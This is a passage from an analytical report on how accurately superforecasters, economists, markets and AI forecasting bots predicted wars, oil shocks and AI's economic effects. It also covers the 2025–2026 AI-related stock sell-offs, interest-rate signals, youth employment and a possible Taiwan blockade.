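In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the tournament's top forecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. The study usually cited for this claim came later. Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project's best method with the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market. On 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the method was 34.7% more accurate.

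Arb found two problems with using this as evidence for superforecasters. First, the project's forecasts came from a mixture of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Second, the analysts traded on a small market, while the project combined survey answers using the most successful of many formulas. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and the simple average of their survey answers was notably worse. The formula therefore probably accounts for much of the 34.7%.

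Two managers at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, largely accepted the criticism. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wrote that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts. They added that the following year a prediction market of superforecasters was about as accurate as the formula, so it would probably have beaten the analysts too. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the two comparisons used different questions. They also noted that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared, so his 30% probably came from other data.

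Forecasts in analysts' ordinary reports are also hard to score because they use phrases such as "a fair chance". Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had five experienced analysts turn the wording of 99 forecasts from 41 reports into probabilities, and found that the agencies' prediction market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the analysts had stated their own forecasts first. The accuracy of the probabilities they read into the reports had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of their own forecasts, so the study may have measured the analysts' own accuracy instead of that of the reports.

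Fairer comparisons show small differences between forecasters and experts. Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to estimate long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The evidence therefore supports trusting people who practise forecasting and track their accuracy, whether or not they are specialists.

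### Interest rates and growth

Superforecasters' best-documented economic record is on central bank decisions, and most of the evidence comes from Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than Polymarket on decisions by several central banks, counting every day on which both had a forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) says that superforecasters have consistently beaten financial markets on the Federal Reserve's decisions. For example, before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, they gave a 100% chance of a cut, while market prices implied a little over 90%.

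Each such victory is worth little. Saying 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by 0.006 when the cut comes and worsens it by 0.154 when it does not. One surprise would cancel the gains from 24 correct forecasts, or three years of scheduled Fed meetings. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is more informative. Futures prices swung sharply towards a halt in the Fed's rate rises, while the superforecasters hardly moved and were right. This is one case, chosen by the company, but it shows forecasters resisting the kind of overreaction markets can have in a crisis.

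Superforecasters have a much shorter record on economic growth. *The Economist* asked them nine questions about 2023 and beyond, and found that they were right on all eight that had resolved, according to Good Judgment's *Full Marks from The Economist*. Two of the eight were growth forecasts, of 3% for the world and 5% for China. Most of the other six outcomes involved little change, such as Vladimir Putin staying in power and no clash over Taiwan, so always forecasting no change would have done nearly as well.

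The ninth question is more relevant to economic damage because it was about severity. The superforecasters expected the war in Ukraine to last beyond 1 October 2024, and it did. When they first answered, in late 2022, it was already clear that Russia would not win quickly.

### Economists and recessions

Economists have a poor record of predicting recessions. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 country-years, about a tenth of the total. In April of the year before, the average private forecast had shown only five of these falls. Forecasters usually cut their figures as a recession approached, but too slowly, and they underestimated its depth until the year was almost over. American forecasters had done the same in 1974.

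Economists miss recessions a year ahead partly because they forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a country grows by 3% in a normal year and shrinks by 2% in a recession. An economist who thinks a recession is 30% likely should forecast growth of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5%. That forecast reflects a serious risk of recession, yet the study would count it as a miss if output fell. This does not excuse misses late in the year, when forecasters already have months of data.

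The three economists also found that official and private forecasts were nearly identical, so the errors are unlikely to come mainly from political pressure on institutions such as the IMF. Forecasters may instead be reluctant to change their minds or to differ much from one another.

In its forecasts for countries affected by war, the IMF was too pessimistic about Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and too optimistic about the Middle East and Central Asia in April 2026. These few forecasts from two wars do not amount to a track record, but they suggest that wartime errors can go in either direction. If so, a government could not correct for them by marking every forecast down.

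### Oil prices

The standard benchmark for oil forecasts is the assumption that the price will stay where it is. In 2010 Ron Alquist and Lutz Kilian found that futures prices tended to predict the price of oil less accurately than this no-change forecast. Surveys of professional forecasters did not reliably beat it either. The gap between futures and current prices varies a great deal, and much of that variation reflects how much refiners value having oil on hand now rather than where prices are going.

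Analysts did worse than the no-change forecast for 2023. Brent's average that year was about $2 above its price in early December 2022, while the average Wall Street forecast was at least $18 too high. After the Strait of Hormuz closed, the futures curve did as well as the no-change forecast. The price on 2 December 2026 was about $8 below Brent's average in May and about $8 above the middle of May's trading range for futures with delivery six to twelve months later.

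These results measure how accurate price forecasts were over many ordinary months. A no-change forecast made in January 2026, when oil cost $61, would have been badly wrong by April, and futures prices were no better a guide. Comparing analysts with the no-change benchmark shows only that they rarely know more than the current price reflects, which doesn't help a government estimate what a closure would cost.

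### AI forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on tournament questions. Metaculus has run a series of contests between forecasting bots and a team of its most accurate human forecasters, called Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how much better or worse the leading bots did than the Pros on an average question, with zero meaning they were equally good.

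| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are too small to be statistically significant. But the score is for a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, and the four most accurate individual forecasters were all human.

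The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion with ForecastBench, a continuous test that includes questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 the best model in its sample had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one built by Cassi AI ranked above them on the market questions.

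Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had made their 2024 predictions mostly alone and had rarely updated them, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The criticism is fair, and the institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also cited the Metaculus contests, saying the Pros had won every time by a large margin, but that margin had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

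A more serious problem is that AI systems may copy the market. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the prices they received, and that none, including the superforecasters' median forecast, reliably beat them. Still, AI forecasts can improve on market prices when the two are combined. The system that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes was less accurate than prediction markets, but combining it with them was more accurate than using the markets alone.

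Copying market prices matters most in a war. A forecasting system that repeats them will repeat any mistakes they contain about how long a closure will last, and its agreement with the market will look like independent confirmation.

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked AI models to analyse the 2026 war with Iran as it unfolded. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. At each one they gave the models only the news available by then and asked several of 42 questions that could be checked against later events. The war began after the models' training data ended, so the models could not simply remember what happened. This is an advantage over tests on past wars, whose outcomes a model may already know.

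The models reasoned better about economics and logistics than about politics, where many governments and leaders sent ambiguous signals. Some anticipated escalation before the bombing began. At first the models expected the crisis to end quickly, and they moved towards predicting a long war of attrition only as the fighting continued. Most human forecasters made the same mistake about the strait. The three researchers intended the study as a record of the models' reasoning and finished it on 18 March, too early to judge most of the models' predictions.

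Astral Codex Ten concluded in July 2026 that bots were perhaps slightly better than top humans in finance and slightly worse elsewhere. It also warned that there is less evidence on long-term or truly unusual events. The closure of a strait that had never closed before is a truly unusual event.

### The questions nobody scores

*The knowability of the future* analyzed about a million resolved contracts and questions and found that collective forecasts were highly calibrated across twelve subjects. But it also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Because many of the questions were about routine events, forecasts could be well calibrated overall and still be poorly calibrated on wars.

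Tournaments favour questions that resolve soon, because organisers need results. All 297 scored questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus contest resolved between January and May. Most published examples from the IARPA tournament are about whether something will happen by a certain date, which tests whether a forecaster foresaw a trigger. A few questions test severity, such as those on when the Strait of Hormuz would reopen. Questions about the economic impact at a given severity, which a finance ministry most needs answered, are rarer still.

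Scored conditional forecasts are rare partly because most conditional questions never resolve. If a tournament asks 100 separate questions of the form "if this strait closes for three months, what will oil cost?", and each closure has a 5% chance of happening, only about five questions will resolve, and forecasts on the other 95 will go unscored. Impact is also hard to measure because nobody can observe what oil would have cost without the disruption.

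Organisers could avoid part of the difficulty by waiting until the event happens before asking their questions. On the day a strait closes, they could ask for the average oil price in the next quarter if fewer than 20 ships a day pass, and again if more than 60 do. One of these conditions would probably be met within months, and the forecast for it could be checked against the public price. The Dallas Fed's economists did something close to this in March 2026, when they published a separate price path for each length of closure. Theirs are among the few forecasts of impact at a given severity that can be checked, but even a perfect score on one closure would show little about how accurate they would be on the next.

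## Forecasts of AI disruption: which lessons carry over

Like forecasts about wars, forecasts of economic disruption by AI make claims about a trigger, its severity and its impact. The trigger is that AI systems become able to do some kind of work. Severity is how far they improve after that and how widely companies use them. Impact is the resulting change in jobs, wages, output and asset prices. Wars usually have a date of outbreak, but AI systems gain abilities step by step, so trigger and severity are harder to separate. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress, but there is much less evidence about its effects on the economy.

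### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included questions about how well AI would do on standard tests over the next few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and AI experts had assigned to the actual results.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
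|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters were much more so. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But one wave of progress caused all four, so the experts' advantage is smaller than that.

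Forecasters underestimated some new technologies and overestimated others. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable power to be much cheaper than it was. Raising every forecast of technological progress would therefore have corrected the underestimates but made these errors worse. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term dangers, so it is not a guide to whose warnings to trust.

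People who follow AI closely did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. They expected 88% on a programming test, where the result was 80.9%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test, where the result was 82%.

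In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The definition required AI to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this happening this century. If it does, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

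The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a new model reached 3.1 hours, achieving in less than three weeks most of the progress that the panel had expected over eight months.

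A forecast can be right that something will happen but wrong about when, as an earlier survey by the same panel shows. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported. The forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the event came 14 years before the deadline.

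### Expected effects on the economy

Economists expect AI to improve a great deal without changing the economy much. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Yet their median forecast of American growth was 2.5% a year, compared with a typical official forecast of 2.0%.

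The survey also asked for conditional forecasts. The median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year if the rapid scenario happened. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. AI would cause about half of the fall by 2050, or about 10 million lost jobs.

The economists expect even very capable AI to have a moderate impact. They write that earlier technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, took decades to raise productivity. They also think that shortages of power and chips, and tasks that still need people, will slow the gains.

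*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, shows how much depends on these assumptions. In its extreme scenario, American output is 32% higher by 2030, and wages in office and other cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. In the economists' rapid scenario, output is only 25% higher by 2050 than in their ordinary forecast. The two comparisons use different baselines, but the scenarios differ mainly in how quickly a given AI ability turns into output. The German gas forecasts also differed mainly over how far a given shock would spread.

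Few forecasts of AI's impact have resolved so far. Epoch AI's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the three companies were earning $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains only a small part of that error. The same forecasters overestimated public worry about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

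### DeepSeek and Nvidia

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its market value, or $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in American history, according to The Edge Singapore. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% that day.

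By 18 February 2025, Nvidia was trading above its price before the sell-off (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). A year later, its shares were up 58% from the sell-off. Spending rose although investors had feared cuts, and analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest about $475 billion in 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Investors were right that AI was becoming cheaper, but they misjudged the impact. If the cost of each AI task falls by 90%, spending falls if customers use less than ten times as much and rises if they use more. A low price elasticity of demand would have justified the sell-off, whereas in an oil shock it makes the price rise sharply.

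The same news was good for companies that use AI. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American firms more exposed to generative AI earned an abnormal return 1.2 percentage points higher than less exposed firms around DeepSeek's release. Nvidia's share price alone would not have shown this difference. The comparison doesn't show whether the market as a whole gained.

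### The sell-offs of early 2026

In 2026 investors feared that AI was becoming too capable for software companies to survive.

| Date in 2026 | News | Fall in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Anthropic's new plug-ins for its Claude Cowork agent automate legal, sales and data work | S&P software index down 4%, or more than $285 billion |
| 20 February | Anthropic launches a tool that finds and fixes security flaws | Security software companies fall |
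| 23 February | Citrini Research's scenario spreads, and Anthropic says its coding tool can help to modernise old IBM programs | IBM down 13%, DoorDash and American Express down at least 6%, S&P 500 down more than 1% |

*Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* describes the first two falls. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reports that some investors blamed the plug-ins for a decline already under way. On 23 February investors were also worried about tariffs, according to Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026).

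Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The firm labelled it a scenario, not a prediction. *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, by Vlastelica and Ford, reported that one strategist was amazed that "a literal work of fiction" could cause such a fall in the actual market.

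The market's overall reaction was less extreme than it looked. If the S&P 500 would fall 38% in the scenario, a 1% drop implies that investors raised the scenario's probability by less than three percentage points. The falls in individual companies' shares were harder to justify, since the memo contained no new facts about those companies.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a rebuttal by Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. The firm argued that demand for software engineers was growing and that companies would not replace workers if computing cost more than labour. The second point is weaker, because the cost of a given AI task has been falling quickly.

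Kalshi offered a contract on the scenario and reported that its price rose from about 10 cents to more than 30 cents in March. The contract pays if three of five conditions are met by July 2028, including unemployment above 10%, a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500 and a fall in consumer prices over a year. None of the conditions mentions AI, and the war with Iran began on 28 February, so some of the rise could reflect fear of a deep recession unrelated to AI.

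The S&P software index lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reported that by 6 October the index was at its highest since November 2025. Analysts had raised their forecasts of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6% since the end of March. Three large security companies had more than doubled in value because their customers were spending heavily on protection in the age of AI, although investors had expected AI to reduce demand for these companies' products when Anthropic launched its security tool in February.

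Chip shares were up 87.5% for the year on 6 October, compared with 5% for software. *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Herbert, 2026), in the Financial Times, reported that by late November the two groups had performed about equally since January. Investors had changed their minds twice in one year about who would gain from AI. The recovery in software shares is good evidence that AI did not damage software profits in 2026, but weaker evidence about later years, which make up most of a company's value. One strategist told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

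### What interest rates imply

Share prices show which companies investors expect to gain or lose, but some economists think interest rates are a better guide to whether AI will transform the whole economy. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years, or to be killed by AI, have little reason to save now. Either belief would reduce saving and push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Long-term real rates were low, so they concluded that markets did not expect either outcome soon.

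A standard formula for the real interest rate shows the reasoning:

*r* = ρ + δ + γ × *g*

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of human extinction, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people are instead certain that growth will jump to 20% in ten years and stay there, average growth over 30 years is 14%, and the 30-year rate is 15%.

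Low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of such a change, but weak evidence against investors seeing a moderate chance of it. A bond's price averages its value across possible futures. In a future where its owner is dead or enormously rich, its payments are worth almost nothing to them, so a 20% chance of such a future lowers the price by only about 20%. Spread over 30 years, this adds less than a percentage point to the annual yield.

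| Chance that growth jumps to 20% in ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about 1.5% in January 2023 to about 2.5% in late 2025. That rise is larger than a 20% chance of AI transformation would produce, but large government deficits could explain it equally well. The simple formula for interest rates also predicts higher rates than economies normally have, so the gap between its prediction and the actual yield is not very informative.

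In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi instead studied how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either lowered their expectations of growth or thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an age of plenty, had become less likely.

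How bond yields move when an AI model is released depends on what investors expected, just as share prices do at the outbreak of a war. If investors expected a better model, yields could fall even though the model was a clear advance. Changes in expected Federal Reserve policy also moved yields a great deal in those years.

A deeper objection is that the formula treats the country as one person who shares in all the growth. If workers expect AI to make shareholders richer and threaten their own jobs, they may save more, which lowers interest rates. Greater uncertainty about growth also lowers rates. Low rates could therefore reflect either investors expecting no transformation or many households fearing one.

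### Young workers' jobs

Evidence on employment is more direct but mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number of workers. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

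These findings are compatible because they measure different things. The American figure is a comparison between groups, like an abnormal return. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second. Exposed employment is now 90 and other employment is 110, a gap of 18%. A large gap can therefore exist without any fall in total employment, although the ten may earn less than they otherwise would have.

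The timing also makes the cause uncertain. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates quickly and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. The Canadian result suggests that these or other general causes explain at least part of the weakness. But the American gap is too large to dismiss, and if companies use AI to avoid hiring beginners, the effect will appear in hiring data long before they reduce their workforces.

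The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected people with a year's experience or less to stay close to their current low as a share of new hires at 15 large technology companies.

### A blockade of Taiwan

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would combine a war shock with an AI shock, because Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including those used to train and run AI models. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

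| Source | Event | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, 2023 | Blockade | 2.8% of world output in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | 5% of world output in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | about 10% of world output in the first year |

The estimates depend on what companies could do without Taiwanese chips. In the Rhodium estimate, up to $1.6 trillion of the loss is revenue manufacturers would lose because they could not get chips. Lost revenue overstates lost output, because a car company that stops production also stops buying steel. But the estimate leaves out wider effects such as bank failures and sanctions, which would add to the loss.

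Bloomberg calculated that industries using chips directly produce 5.6% of world output. Shutting them all down for a year would therefore cost slightly more than Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade, even though that estimate also includes trade barriers and falling financial markets. The IMF made similar assumptions about financial markets in its more pessimistic scenarios for the war with Iran, but the financial panic did not happen.

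Advanced chips would be harder to replace than Russian gas or Gulf oil. Germany bought gas from other suppliers within months, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but far too few to replace its Taiwanese output. Chips are small and valuable, so companies can store them and fly them out more easily than oil. A blockade of Taiwan could still stop production by cutting off fuel, since the island imports almost all its energy and stores only enough natural gas for about 11 days.

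AI investment offset some of the damage from the Hormuz closure, but a blockade of Taiwan would also stop much of that investment.

Estimates of the odds are less precise than the cost figures. In a survey that the Atlantic Council published in early 2025, 65% of experts agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, but that is the share who thought it likely, not a 65% probability. Even a 50% chance over ten years is about 7% a year, and part of that covers an invasion without a long blockade. If a blockade had a 7% chance each year and would cost 5% of world output, the expected loss would be 0.35% of output a year. The IMF's estimate of the Iran war's effect on world growth in 2026 was about the same size.

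The cost figures are also based on a long disruption. A two-week blockade would mostly delay deliveries, and the Hormuz forecasts show how hard it is to judge how long a closure will last, even after it has begun.

### Where the analogy with war breaks down

The most important lesson of the oil and gas shocks is that buyers find substitutes, which makes the damage smaller than simple calculations suggest. With AI, substitution can instead increase the harm to workers, because AI is the substitute for their labor. The easier it is to replace people with AI, the more workers can lose when AI gets cheaper.

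Suppose companies spend equal amounts on people and AI for some kind of work, and AI then becomes 90% cheaper relative to wages. The share of spending that goes to people depends on the elasticity of substitution between people and AI.

| Elasticity of substitution between people and AI | Share of spending that goes to people |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9% |

If the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is 0.5, the two work best together, so cheaper AI makes workers more valuable. If it is 2, companies mostly switch to AI. Output rises in every case, so forecasts of fast growth and of great harm to workers can both be right. A cut in the oil supply, by contrast, makes the world as a whole poorer.

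Policy helped in several of the war cases, and it could help again. Emergency banknotes stopped a collapse in 1914, and German subsidies limited the losses of 2022. But governments had tools for those shocks, such as oil reserves and interest rates, whereas a central bank cannot restore demand for a skill that AI supplies cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's economists thought retraining would raise the share of adults in the workforce by one percentage point by 2030 in the rapid scenario, offsetting less than a third of the fall they expected. Almost 72% of them supported such a programme, but on average they gave only a 10% chance that the government would adopt it.

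Forecasters also have much weaker base rates for AI. Researchers have studied hundreds of wars, but only a few technologies have changed most kinds of work, and economists largely base their expectation of slow adoption on those few. Electricity needed new factories and wiring, whereas companies can add an AI model to computers they already own. Slow adoption remains plausible because companies still have to reorganise their work, but the speed of electrification is not a reliable guide to how fast AI will spread.

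Most war shocks can also reverse, as when ships return after a strait reopens. Companies can abandon an AI product that works badly, but AI is unlikely to lose its abilities, so waiting for conditions to return to normal is a poor strategy for people whose jobs it can do.

Closing a strait can also remove no more oil than passed through it, but AI has no similar limit, and its abilities keep growing after companies begin to use it. A study of its effects in 2026 measures the impact of the models companies were using then, most of them weaker than the newest ones. If the newest models improve as fast as the time-horizon record did in spring 2026, the study may be out of date while economists are still debating it.

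### False alarms and false comfort

Solid evidence supports the view that warnings about AI are overdone. Nvidia recovered from DeepSeek within weeks, and software companies recovered within months. Three years after ChatGPT's release, researchers still found no widespread job losses. Even forecasters who expect rapid progress in AI overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Like warnings of oil at $380 a barrel, warnings about AI are often based on the largest possible shock and the assumption that nobody adapts.

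One argument that past resilience gives false comfort is that forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, and that a mathematical breakthrough they thought could take until 2040 came in 2026. In the Gulf, each crisis that passed without a closure of the Strait of Hormuz made the next one look safer, until Iran closed the strait.

The calm of 2026 also fits both views. In Citrini's scenario, shares keep rising until October 2026 and the crisis comes over the following two years, so both Citrini and its critics would have expected a recovery in software shares by October. As with the peso problem, investors can learn little about a danger from a few quiet years before anyone expected it to arrive.

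The economists who expect modest effects are very unsure about the extreme case, the rapid scenario. Their 80% ranges for 2050 ran from 1% to 7% for annual growth and from 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults working or looking for work. The top of the second range is close to today's share, while the bottom is more than a quarter below it.
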